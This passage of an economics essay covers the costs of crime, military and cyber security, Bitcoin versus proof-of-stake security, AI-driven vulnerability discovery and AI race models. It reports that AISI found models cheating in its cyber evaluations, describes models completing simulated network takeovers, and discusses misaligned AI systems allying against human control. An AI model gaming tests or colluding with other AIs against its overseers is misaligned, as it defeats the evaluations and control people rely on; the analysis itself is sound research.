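Other researchers get very different totals. *Incidence and Costs of Personal and Property Crimes in the USA, 2017* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) estimated $2.6 trillion, of which $620 billion was monetary and the rest was lost quality of life. *Costs of Crime* (US Government Accountability Office, 2017) found published estimates from $690 billion to $3.41 trillion. It lists four methods: tracing the effect of crime on markets, using jury awards, asking people what they would pay for less crime, and adding up separate categories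 as Anderson did. Each has limitations, and the experts GAO surveyed had no common approach. Much of the disagreement comes from putting a price on suffering. Spending on police and alarms is easier to measure, though a gate or a watchdog may also serve other purposes.

Anderson's three studies don't show whether the burden of crime grows with wealth. His net estimate rose from more than $1 trillion in *The Aggregate Burden of Crime* (1999) to $2.86–3.92 trillion by 2021. Relative to output, it went from roughly 12% to 12–18%, but he added new categories along the way. Crimes against households and individuals fell from 40 million in 1995 to 18.7 million in 2010. Anderson points out that if extra prevention caused this fall, the total cost of crime may not have fallen with it.

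Precautions can also be a good investment. *Public Safety through Private Action* found that security spending by business districts in Los Angeles brought social benefits worth about 20 times the cost. This is evidence against treating private guards as pure waste, though they can still count as security spending in the sense used here, since the districts would not need them if nobody stole. A precaution that only sends the burglar next door is a worse investment, because the neighbor then has to buy one too.

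The United States spends roughly 3.1% of its yearly output on the military, 1.4% on police, courts and prisons, and 3% on private precautions. These figures come from different years and the last is uncertain, but they suggest a total of 7% to 8%, more than twice the military share alone. This total excludes legal services, which make up somewhat more than 1% of output. Civil litigation would add to security spending, but lawyers also write wills and contracts that clients would want even if they had no opponent.

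### Counting guards instead of dollars

The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev use the term *guard labor* for jobs that mainly protect property and enforce rules. *Guards, Workers, Machines* (Frase 2014) quotes a description of this work as "guarding stuff rather than making stuff". By Bowles and Jayadev's broad count, guard labor grew from 6% of the US labor force in 1890 to 26% in 2002.

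Supervisors account for about three quarters of this increase, having gone from 0.8% of the labor force to 15.7%, which makes it weaker evidence for a rising share than it first appears. Bowles and Jayadev count supervisors because they watch workers who might otherwise shirk, and unemployed people because the fear of unemployment keeps workers diligent. Supervisors also train people and solve problems, as Bowles and Jayadev acknowledge, and a company would want that done even if its workers were perfectly honest. Since no one pays unemployed people to deter shirking either, most of the broad count doesn't belong in security spending.

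The military part of the count fell from 5.4% of the labor force in 1966 to 1.5% in 2002, while the numbers of police, prison staff and private guards grew. Bowles and Jayadev later excluded ordinary supervisors and the unemployed from their definition. (Roughly) Daily reports the result as 5.2 million workers in 2011, or about 3.4% of the labor force. That count includes soldiers, people who make weapons, and more than a million private guards. The number of private guards had nearly doubled since 1980, so their share of the labor force rose by about a third.

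The Guardian (2017) found that at least half of the world's people live in countries where private security workers outnumber the police.

Comparisons between rich countries suggest that inequality matters more than wealth. The broad count came to about a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland and more than a fifth in Britain and the United States, and it was closely correlated with income inequality. But almost all of that correlation came from supervisors, and Bowles and Jayadev don't claim that inequality caused it. They also warn that paid guards are only part of the effort. A Swiss neighbor may complain in person about a loud party when an American would call the police, and statistics don't record the neighbor's effort.

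### What war destroys

Military budgets don't measure the damage that armies do. NATO's definition of defense spending excludes payments for war damage, and SIPRI's excludes veterans' benefits. The figure for Ukraine's military spending, 40% of output, therefore leaves out its ruined homes and power stations.

Some damage lasts long after the fighting stops. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, and the island has been divided ever since. A study cited by Caruso and Xiang found that in 2003, income per person in the north was a third of that in the south, and the north attracted an eighth as many tourists.

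Blomberg and Hess estimated that conflict costs an average of 8% of consumption, which is more than three times the current military share, although the two percentages are measured against different totals. War also raises later military budgets, because governments replace the weapons they have used. The missiles in the American budget request for 2027 count as new spending, but many would only restore the stock the country had before the war with Iran.

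### Turning guns back into butter

Some military spending produces things that civilians can use, but the scope for this is limited because most of the money doesn't pay for research. CSIS finds that personnel took 35% of the average NATO member's defense budget in 2025, and equipment, including research and development, took 32%. In the same year, the United States spent $9.9 billion on its Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles. Research for such programs might lead to better civilian reactors or materials, but the submarines themselves have no civilian use.

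When people serve as soldiers, the economy loses whatever they would have produced in other jobs. Their pay doesn't offset this loss, even though they spend it on things they want. Where governments draft soldiers and pay them little, as the United States did until 1973, the military budget understates the loss.

The *peace dividend* of the 1990s, the savings from smaller armies after the Cold War, shows that much of yearly military spending can return to civilian use. US military spending fell from 6% to 3% of output in little more than a decade, and active-duty troops fell from about 2.2 million to 1.4 million. At today's output, 3% would be more than $900 billion a year. Some of the savings helped turn the federal deficit into a surplus by 1998, which left more money for private investment. Conversable Economist's *Snapshots of global defense spending* (2026) points to a decline in world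 military spending in the same years.

The peace dividend came after one rival collapsed, so it is weak evidence about whether two strong rivals can disarm together. It has also partly reversed. In 2025 Germany's military spending exceeded 2% of GDP for the first time since 1990.

How much the Cold War build-up reduced growth depends partly on who paid for it. Robert Higgs, in a paper for the Cato Institute, divided US output into military purchases, other government purchases, and private output. He called a build-up "capitalist" if other government programs shrank to make room for it, and "socialist" if the private share shrank. He identified build-ups in 1950–53, in 1965–68 and from 1978 on. In later work he concluded that the private sector bore essentially the whole cost of increases in the military share.

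That would make them "socialist" build-ups by Higgs's definition, and it fits the complaint that arms crowd out private investment. But his three-way split combines consumption and investment in one private category, so it doesn't show how much each fell. If families bought fewer cars, the loss ended with the build-up, but if companies built fewer factories, the economy stayed smaller for years afterward.

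### Why the share stayed low

Nuclear weapons probably held down the share of output spent on the military after 1945. A war between nuclear powers would destroy most of what they were fighting over, so extra guns are nearly worthless in the bargaining models. But deterrence could still be expensive. The United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of warheads, and the United States still spent about 9% of its output on the military in the 1960s.

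American predominance was probably just as important. Weaker rivals had little hope of catching up, and allies could rely on American forces for protection. Caruso and Xiang cite a 1980 study that found Britain did this. The American lead is shrinking. The United States still accounted for a third of world military spending in 2025, but it spent 2.8 times as much as China, down from 3.2 times a year earlier. In the contest models, rivals of nearly equal strength spend a much larger share than very unequal ones.

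The kind of wealth people own may also have changed the share. An invader can seize an oil field and keep it running, but would find it much harder to seize the skills of a software company's staff. Of the ten countries with the highest military shares in 2025, six are major oil or gas exporters: Algeria, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan, Oman and Kuwait. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of them have dangerous neighbors and oil revenue goes straight to governments, which could also explain their high shares. If the kind of wealth does matter, the share could rise again wherever wealth consists mainly of things an attacker can take intact.

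A country's average spending depends heavily on rare emergencies. The United States in 1944 and Ukraine in 2025 both spent close to 40% of output, not far from the half that the textbook contest model predicts when rivals can take everything. Ukraine could spend this much partly because its partners gave its state budget $52 billion that year. A country that spends 2.5% of output in ordinary years and 40% in emergency years averages 3.4% if one year in 40 is an emergency, and more than 6% if one year in ten is.

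## Whether digital security costs rise with the value protected

Encryption is one of the few kinds of protection whose cost hardly depends on the value of what it protects. A bank can use the same cipher for a $10 payment and a $10 billion one. Bitcoin's security spending, by contrast, has to grow in proportion to what an attacker could gain. The cost of securing ordinary software falls somewhere in between. If computers come to hold and manage most wealth, the share of wealth spent on security will depend largely on whether software is more like encryption or Bitcoin in this respect.

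### Longer keys

An encryption key is a secret number. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. An attacker who could test a trillion trillion keys a second would take about five million years on average to find a 128-bit key. If the secret becomes a thousand times more valuable and the attacker buys a thousand times as many computers, adding ten bits to the key brings the average time back to about five million years, because 2^10 is 1,024.

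Going from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key in AES, the standard cipher, takes about 40% more computation, which the data's owner barely notices. The owner's encryption costs depend on the amount of data and hardly at all on its value.

At 256 bits, an attacker needs about 10^77 calculations for a full search. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, estimates that a trillion times the computing power of Amazon's cloud business, running for the age of the universe, would complete about 10^45 of them.

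This protection works only against guessing. It fails if somebody steals the key or finds a mathematical shortcut, such as the one large quantum computers would make possible against some widely used systems. A computer that manages wealth has to use its keys, so an attacker who can't break the cipher will look for a flaw in the software that uses them.

### What Bitcoin has to pay its miners

Computers around the world, rather than a bank, keep Bitcoin's accounts. They hold copies of one list of payments, and about every ten minutes one of them adds a new block of payments to it. Computers called *miners* compete to add the next block by making enormous numbers of random guesses. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of all the miners' computing power, and the winner gets a reward. This method is called *proof of work*. If two versions of the list conflict, the computers accept the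 one that took more computation to produce.

Anyone with more computing power than all the honest miners combined can rewrite recent payments and so spend the same money twice. Budish asks how much the system must pay its miners to make this unprofitable.

Let *N* be the honest miners' total computing power, *c* the cost of running one unit of it for the time one block takes, and *p* the reward for a block. Miners keep joining until the reward only just covers their costs, so

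*Nc* = *p*.

This is the prize contest with very many small rivals, who together spend the whole prize. Now suppose an attacker brings *A* times as much computing power as the honest miners and needs it for *t* blocks. The attack costs *AtNc*. If *V* is the gain from it, the attack doesn't pay as long as

*AtNc* > *V*.

Since *Nc* equals *p*, the reward for each block must satisfy

*p* > *V*/(*At*).

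The attacker chooses *A* to minimize *At*. A bare majority of the computing power costs less to run than a larger share but takes longer to overtake the honest list. In Budish's main example, sellers wait an hour before handing over the goods, and the attacker reverses an hour's worth of payments. With a 51% share, the attack takes about 57 blocks on average and costs the equivalent of 59 block rewards. The cheapest attack uses a 59% share, takes 14 blocks and costs 20 rewards. To deter it, each reward must be at least a twentieth of *V*.

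The system has to pay this 5 percent every ten minutes, or about 52,560 times a year. Security against an attack worth $1 billion therefore costs $50 million per block, or $2.6 trillion a year. For an attack worth $40 billion, the yearly cost is about equal to world output in 2023.

Bitcoin's miners received about $250,000 per block in the years before 2024, or $13 billion a year. That was roughly 1% of the currency's peak value up to then, and mining used between 0.3% and 0.8% of the world's electricity. By Budish's formula, a block reward of that size protects against attacks worth up to $5 million. The main part of the reward halves about every four years, so the protection shrinks unless fees or the price of a bitcoin rise enough to offset the cut.

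The costs fall if sellers wait longer. If the waiting time and the period of reversed payments add up to a week, security against a $10 billion attack costs $478 billion a year. But the attacker earns the rewards for the blocks it adds. If it is as efficient as the honest miners and the attack doesn't lower the currency's price, these rewards cover all its costs, so no reward is high enough to deter it.

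In each version, if the amount that could be stolen grows a thousandfold, the cost of security does too. Budish quotes Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the rival currency Ethereum, who complained in 2016 that attack and defense cost the same under proof of work, so the defender has no advantage.

### Making the attacker lose more

Budish's explanation for why nobody has attacked Bitcoin, if $250,000 per block protects against only a $5 million attack, is that miners now use specialized chips that are useless for anything else. If an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the attacker would lose the whole value of its equipment, about $12.5 billion at the rewards of the time, on top of a few hours' running costs. This makes protection roughly 2,500 times cheaper.

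| Gain from an attack | Reward needed per block | Reward needed per year | Per year, if the attacker also loses its equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $2.6 billion | about $1 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $2.6 trillion | about $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $263 trillion | about $105 billion |

The last column still rises in step with the gain. The safety it describes is also odd, because the attacker is punished only if everyone else's bitcoins lose their value too. An attacker who had bet on a collapse would welcome it. In April 2024, traders on the major crypto exchanges held about $24 billion in Bitcoin futures, which can be used to make such bets.

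*Proof of stake*, which Ethereum adopted in 2022, is the main alternative. Participants lock up some of the currency and vote on new blocks in proportion to their stake. In *More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain* (2019), Gans and Gandal extended an early version of Budish's model and found that a sustainable network costs the same either way. Proof of stake replaces spending on machines and electricity with money that its owners can't use for anything else. Gans and Gandal also found that limiting the number of participants saves no more than a well-chosen reward would.

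Unlike mining chips, however, locked money can be confiscated. In Ethereum's system, a block needs votes from two thirds of the stake. If two conflicting blocks both pass, at least a third of the stake must have voted for both, and the software can destroy that stake without taking anything from honest participants.

To make an attacker lose at least *V*, the total stake must be worth at least 3*V*. If participants want 3% a year for locking up their money, security costs roughly 9% of *V* a year, compared with more than 2,600 times *V* under basic proof of work. The cost is still proportional to *V*, but it is small enough for ordinary finance.

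Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, proved that confiscation can work, but only if the attacker holds less than two thirds of the stake, honest participants stay active, and messages arrive within a known time. If honest participants may come and go, no system can reliably punish an attacker with half of the resources without also punishing others, because latecomers can't tell which half was lying. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, an attacker with a third of the stake can escape punishment by selling it before anyone notices. Defending against an attacker above these limits requires outside help, such as courts.

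Courts are also why ordinary finance is much cheaper to protect. A bank robber has to overcome the guards, then the police who come to help them, and may still go to prison. The same police and courts protect thousands of banks, and the threat of punishment deters most robbers without being carried out. Budish adds US spending on police, courts and prisons to everything the American financial industry earns for its work, and gets about $1 trillion a year. That total greatly overstates the cost of security, yet it is only 0.1% of the value of the industry's transactions. Rivals with no court above them can't share costs this way, so they would be closer to Bitcoin's position, though they could still threaten to retaliate.

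### A contest in computing budgets

AI systems now do much of the search for software flaws, and their owners pay by the *token*, a fragment of text or code that the system reads or writes. Breunig (2026) argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that this turns security into a spending race, in which defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them.

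If digital security costs rise with the value protected, cheaper AI doesn't reduce what defenders spend. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026), a review of the debate, quotes Breunig's argument that the market value of a successful attack determines how much both sides spend. By that argument, a bank that held a thousand times as much money behind the same software would have to spend a thousand times as much searching it for flaws.

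Breunig was reacting to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organizations in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level security tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. AISI also ran the model on a simulated company network, where a full takeover takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

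In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. By late July, according to Crosley, four publicly released models had also finished, along with one *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run.

Breunig's argument is based on the finding that the best models kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. In separate work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than tests usually allow. Earlier models stopped improving much sooner.

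Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes as antirez, thinks proof of work is the wrong comparison. Enough random guesses always produce a winning block, but a program can only do so many things, so repeated searches by the same model eventually cover the same ground. After that, the model's intelligence is the limit. His example is a flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD. Finding it requires understanding how several separate defects combine. He tried weaker models on it and concluded that they would not find it however long they ran. On this view, the advantage goes to whoever gets the better model first.

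AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model through the first 11 steps of the network test, then stalled with plenty of tokens left, which fits antirez's argument. But nobody has yet found the budget at which the strongest models stop improving, so Breunig may be right about the models that matter most.

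People have examined the Firefox browser for decades, yet AI models are still finding flaws in it. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that an earlier Claude model found 22 and that Mythos Preview then helped to find 271. The two searches may have differed in effort as well as in the model used, but the results suggest that a program one model has searched is not safe from the next. Owners would have to repeat the search with every better model, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for these abilities fell from eight months to 4.7. This recurring cost depends on the amount of code and the pace of AI progress, and only indirectly on the value protected.

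### What the searches cost

Breunig estimated that one attempt at the simulated network cost $12,500. Crosley points out that Breunig priced every token at the rate for text the model writes, which is five times the rate for text it reads. Crosley estimates that an attempt by Mythos Preview cost a few hundred dollars. At the prices AISI published in July, a full 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 for two of Anthropic's other models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another Chinese model. None of these four models finished the network.

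At that price, an attacker can afford repeated failures. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about 97% of the time, if the target doesn't react. Real targets often do react, but AISI's network had no defenders, the model started with access to it, and setting off alarms had no consequences. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to be cautious about the success rates.

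Defenders pay just as little for tokens. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine public bodies used AI models to search their published code for vulnerabilities. They spent £13,000 on tokens and made 407 findings, about £32 each. Some of the problems were already known and under control. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of them.

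AISI then searched a copy of its own research platform. One model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost under £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost under £1,000, according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*.

Staff time was the larger expense. Having a model simply read the source code took the most of it, although that had looked like the easiest approach. The model reported many seemingly serious problems that turned out to be harmless or deliberate, and AISI needed its most experienced engineers to sort them out. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre likewise found that models report possible flaws far faster than people can check them.

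So far, defenders' main cost is checking findings and repairing the flaws, which grows with the number of findings. They spend only a few thousand pounds on tokens, far less than they would if they were really competing on computing budgets. That could change once AI systems do most of the checking and repairing too.

### Four months' head start

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could search important software for flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, and that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and repair them.

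Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, notes that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details others would need to check its account. He also disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. AISI's results are evidence that Mythos is better at attacks in general, but they don't compare how well models find unknown flaws in real software.

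Defenders had little time to make repairs. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. At the end of August, a Chinese company released the weights of GLM-5.3. Crosley cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had the better tool to themselves for less than five months.

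They used that time to find a great many flaws first. Whether they stayed ahead depends on how many repairs had reached users by September, and the published figures don't show this. Nine public bodies can repair their own code within weeks. A flaw in a widely used program is harder to fix, because its maintainers have to write a repair and then millions of users have to install it. Publishing the repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. In one case Crosley describes, a model took eight hours and about $20 to turn a published repair into a working attack on systems that hadn't installed it. Anthropic has since begun to move its support from finding flaws to repairing them, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

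Willison (2026), discussing Breunig's argument, pointed out that when any user of a shared program spends tokens on securing it, all its users benefit. A thousand companies that rely on one program can split the cost of one search for vulnerabilities. Breunig added that a widely used program is also a more valuable target, so attackers will spend more on it.

### Software that stays fixed

The best counterexample to an endless search is *formally verified* software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it does what its specification says. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, and a computer can check every step of it.

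The proof rules out whole classes of flaws, so attackers gain nothing by searching for them, whatever their budget. Like encryption, the proof costs the same whether the machine running seL4 guards $1,000 or $1 billion, and every machine that runs the code can rely on it. The owners pay again only when they change the code, and they can often reuse much of the proof.

Verification has remained rare because proofs have cost far more than the code, and most programs are much longer than seL4 and change every week. AI systems that write proofs could make verification affordable for many more programs. But a proof covers only what its specification describes, and it assumes that the hardware works. The flaw in AISI's platform came from how engineers had configured a cloud service, so verifying individual programs would not have removed it. Somebody would have had to specify who may read whose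 data across the entire system and prove that the system enforces those rules.

### Spending and losses today

The market research company Gartner forecast that organizations worldwide would spend $213 billion on information security products and services in 2025. That is about 0.2% of world output, less than a tenth of the military share. The forecast leaves out the wages of companies' own security staff, so the full share is higher.

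Estimated losses from cyber attacks, which are not security spending, are larger. *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (2025), published by the British government's technology department (DSIT), estimates that significant attacks cost businesses £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP. An attack counts as significant if it costs at least £500, and the average cost is almost £195,000. Separate estimates put the cost of stolen intellectual property at £1 billion to £8.5 billion a year, but the department warns against adding the figures together because the studies used different methods.

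Yearly averages also don't show how much a single attack can cost. *Cybercrime* (Rigby, 2026), a British Treasury minister's answer to a question in Parliament, attributes a 0.17% fall in GDP in September 2025 to the drop in car production after an attack on Jaguar Land Rover. It also cites an official estimate that an attack on critical infrastructure could temporarily raise government borrowing by £30 billion, about twice the yearly cost of all significant attacks on British businesses.

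## What AI changes in the cost of rivalry

A six-month head start matters little in an economy that doubles every 25 years. But if AI systems and robots can build more of themselves, and an owner's resources double every two months, the same head start makes that owner eight times as rich as a rival growing at the same rate. AI could also change how many rivals there are, what they can take from one another, and whether they can check one another's promises.

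### A lead measured in months

The table shows how many times richer the leader is than a rival who grows in the same way but started later.

| Head start | Wealth doubles every two years | Every six months | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| 6 months | 1.19 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 months | 1.41 | 4 | 64 |

If both sides spend the same share of their wealth on guns and decisiveness is 1, meaning each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on guns, a leader eight times as rich wins 89% of the time. AI can therefore turn a small lead into a decisive one by widening the gap in wealth, without changing how battles work.

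In the table, the ratio between the rivals stays the same as they grow. Tom Davidson argued in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that it could increase. If AI does the research, a larger economy can do more of it, improve its technology faster and so grow faster. An actor that starts with more than half of the world's resources and doesn't trade could then gain an ever larger share of output.

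As an invented example, suppose an economy of size 60 grows 6% a year, one of size 40 grows 4%, and each growth rate rises in proportion to the economy's size. The two economies reach 150 and 67 after 10 years, and 1,500 and 111 after 16 years. The leader's share of the total rises from 60% to 93% over the 16 years. In a contest over everything at decisiveness 1, the two sides together would spend half of their resources on guns at the start but only about a quarter after 16 years, because the poorer side could no longer match the richer side's spending.

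This works only if the leader keeps its technology to itself, growth doesn't reach a limit first, and the rest of the world stays behind despite having every reason to pool its resources. No country produces half of world output today. A company would have even more trouble, since it depends on other people's chips and electricity, and its government can step in.

The main argument against decisive leads is that rivals can imitate the leader. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities, and a spy who copies a closed model's weights can close the gap immediately. Chips are harder to copy. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making them. He was defending his government's export limits, but if he is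 right, a lead in hardware lasts much longer than a lead in software.

Until someone has a lasting lead, the prospect of one gives near-equal rivals a strong reason to spend and those falling behind a reason to attack while they still can.

### Who counts as a rival

In the contest models, more rivals mean more waste, so it matters how many independent parties AI creates. A million copies of one system count as a single party if they all have the same goal. But AI systems that pursue goals of their own would be additional rivals, which a count of countries and companies would miss.

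Such systems might also join forces. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues against the hope that people could keep control by playing AI systems with different goals against one another. It says such systems could plausibly learn to trust each other by inspecting each other's code, though its argument doesn't depend on this. For people, many misaligned AIs might then amount to one large opponent.

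Even if AI systems serve people, their effect on rivalry depends on which people they serve. In a discussion titled *Even if we solve alignment Moloch can still kill us*, one participant expects aligned AIs to coordinate against excessive competition, because doing so serves human interests and they would be good at it. Another replies that these AIs may serve companies and armies instead of individuals, and that the organizations with the most ruthless AIs would gradually gain power. The reply fits present conditions better, since companies and governments control the most capable systems. The rivals are therefore still organizations, and better AI helps them coordinate only if they want to.

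Owners may also have to guard against their own AI. That work is partly security spending, because a hostile AI would respond to whatever its guards did. But training a system to follow instructions also makes it more useful, so only part of the cost counts as security spending.

### What others can take

If AI systems do the work of skilled staff, the skills are stored in data centers, where an attacker can capture, copy or destroy them. This is the best reason to expect the insecure portion of wealth to rise. In the simple guns-and-butter model, an increase in that portion from 10% to 50% would raise the share spent on guns from 5% to 25%.

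On the other hand, when a thief copies a model, the owner loses its lead and some income but can keep using the model. Owners could also encrypt their models and build chips that stop working for unauthorized users. Capturing a data center would then bring little gain, though destroying it would still hurt the owner.

AI and robots could make weapons much cheaper too, but that doesn't necessarily save money. Under the ratio form, if the price of a gun falls to a tenth for both sides, each buys ten times as many and spends the same share. Under the difference form, cheaper guns lead both sides to spend more, and rivals who each kept 10 units of butter would keep only 1. Spending falls only if some level of protection is enough no matter what the other side buys.

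The same robots and chips could make both weapons and civilian goods. A country with flexible factories might keep a small arsenal in peacetime and switch the factories to weapons if a threat appeared, which would keep its security share low. But its neighbors would then have to treat its whole economy as a potential arsenal. Getting it to scrap its weapons wouldn't make them safe, and they might respond by trying to grow their own economies faster. Such a race is less wasteful than an ordinary arms race, since most of what the rivals build is useful in peacetime.

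### Less time to react

Faster weapons can make surprise attacks more effective. If an AI-directed force could disable an opponent within minutes, each side would need expensive forces that could survive a first strike, and peace would be harder to keep at any level of spending. But speed also helps defenders, because rivals that can detect a build-up and respond within days need fewer weapons standing ready.

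In "Racing Toward Clarity", a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AI development could make rivalry more stable. The title suggests one possible reason. While nobody knows what advanced AI can do, each side has to prepare for the worst, so a short period of uncertainty might cost less than a long one. The danger is that one side will be clearly ahead when the uncertainty ends.

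### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early and influential model of an AI race. Teams differ in capability, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e*, or enmity, is how much a team minds losing to a rival.

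Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It stays behind only if

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40%. With no lead, safety falls to zero.

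Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. When both teams know both capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises to 67%, because teams in a close race give up most of their safety.

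The cost of this race would not appear in any security budget, because teams give up safety rather than money. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the model of this race doesn't explain how much teams invest. Working at the research institute RAND, they model when two countries would speed up work on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

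Each country chooses a normal pace or a faster one that neglects risks. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner gets *A* and the other gets *B*. At equal speed, each has an even chance of winning, while a country that keeps the normal pace against a faster rival wins with a probability *x* below one half. If either speeds up, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Speeding up is then the better choice whatever the other country does if

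(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, the left side is 12. If *c* is 10, both countries race and expect 60 each, compared with 70 each at the normal pace. If *c* is 20, neither wants to race alone, but each still prefers to race if it expects the other to. They may both keep the normal pace and get 70 each, or both race and get 50 each. The larger danger therefore makes cooperation possible, but if mistrust leads both to race, each loses 20 instead of 10.

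In a longer version, the countries choose a pace in every round until one of them develops AGI. Restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the normal pace brings good returns in the meantime. It gets harder as AGI approaches, because there is less future cooperation to lose. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and the same stakes. They acknowledge that a follower might gain more than the leader by learning from the leader's work, which would change the result.

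*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, adds sabotage to the analysis. In its basic game, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The prospect of new "wonder weapons", the option of a pre-emptive strike and repeated play all make the rivalry worse, although repetition often helps rivals cooperate in other models. Shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate against the spread of the technology.

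Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any country that tried to dominate through AI could expect its rivals to disable the project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither side could strike the other's AI hard enough without nuclear weapons. If sabotage is tempting but too weak to deter anyone, both sides pay for attacks and for protection against them while continuing to race.

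*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand shocks instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. This is still security spending, but making networks and data centers more resilient shrinks the insecure portion of wealth without threatening anyone, so it gives rivals little reason to spend more in return. The other half of the plan, developing new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, could well provoke a response.

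### How much of the AI boom is a contest?

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). About 93% came from data centers. At that rate, data-center sales would total about $430 billion a year, equal to roughly 0.4% of world output or 15% of world military spending. Buyers also pay for buildings, electricity and staff, so total spending on AI is higher.

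Most of this spending is not for security, because a company without competitors would still buy chips to serve paying customers. The same data center can be used to write software for a hospital and to search a foreign network for flaws, and a better model helps with both. Competition also benefits customers, who get better and cheaper models.

Rivalry adds costs because several companies train similar models in secret when one would be enough. They also buy computing capacity before its price falls. If a company could build a $100 billion data center for $70 billion by waiting a year, building it now costs an extra $30 billion, minus the value of the extra year of service. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the AGI race.

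China's effort to replace American chips is a clearer case. AsiaOne reports that the best chip China can buy under license is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent says Chinese companies order few because they are trying to build their own supply. Without the rivalry, China would have much less reason to duplicate an existing industry, though it would still have some because a new supplier can bring prices down.

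High chip prices make the race appear to consume more resources than it does. If rivals bid up the price of scarce chips, the extra money is mainly a transfer to Nvidia's shareholders, who can spend it on things they want. Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion in the quarter, more than half its revenue.

Military AI fairly clearly counts as security spending, and world military spending already includes most of it. Even if a tenth of all military budgets went to AI, that would be about $290 billion a year, less than Nvidia's data-center sales.

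The contest part of civilian AI investment is therefore probably small for now, but its growth is worth watching. If a third of Nvidia's data-center sales came from rivalry alone, which is only a guess, that third would equal a little over 0.1% of world output. Three more doublings would take Nvidia's total data-center sales to about 3% of today's world output, above the military share.

### A deal among machines

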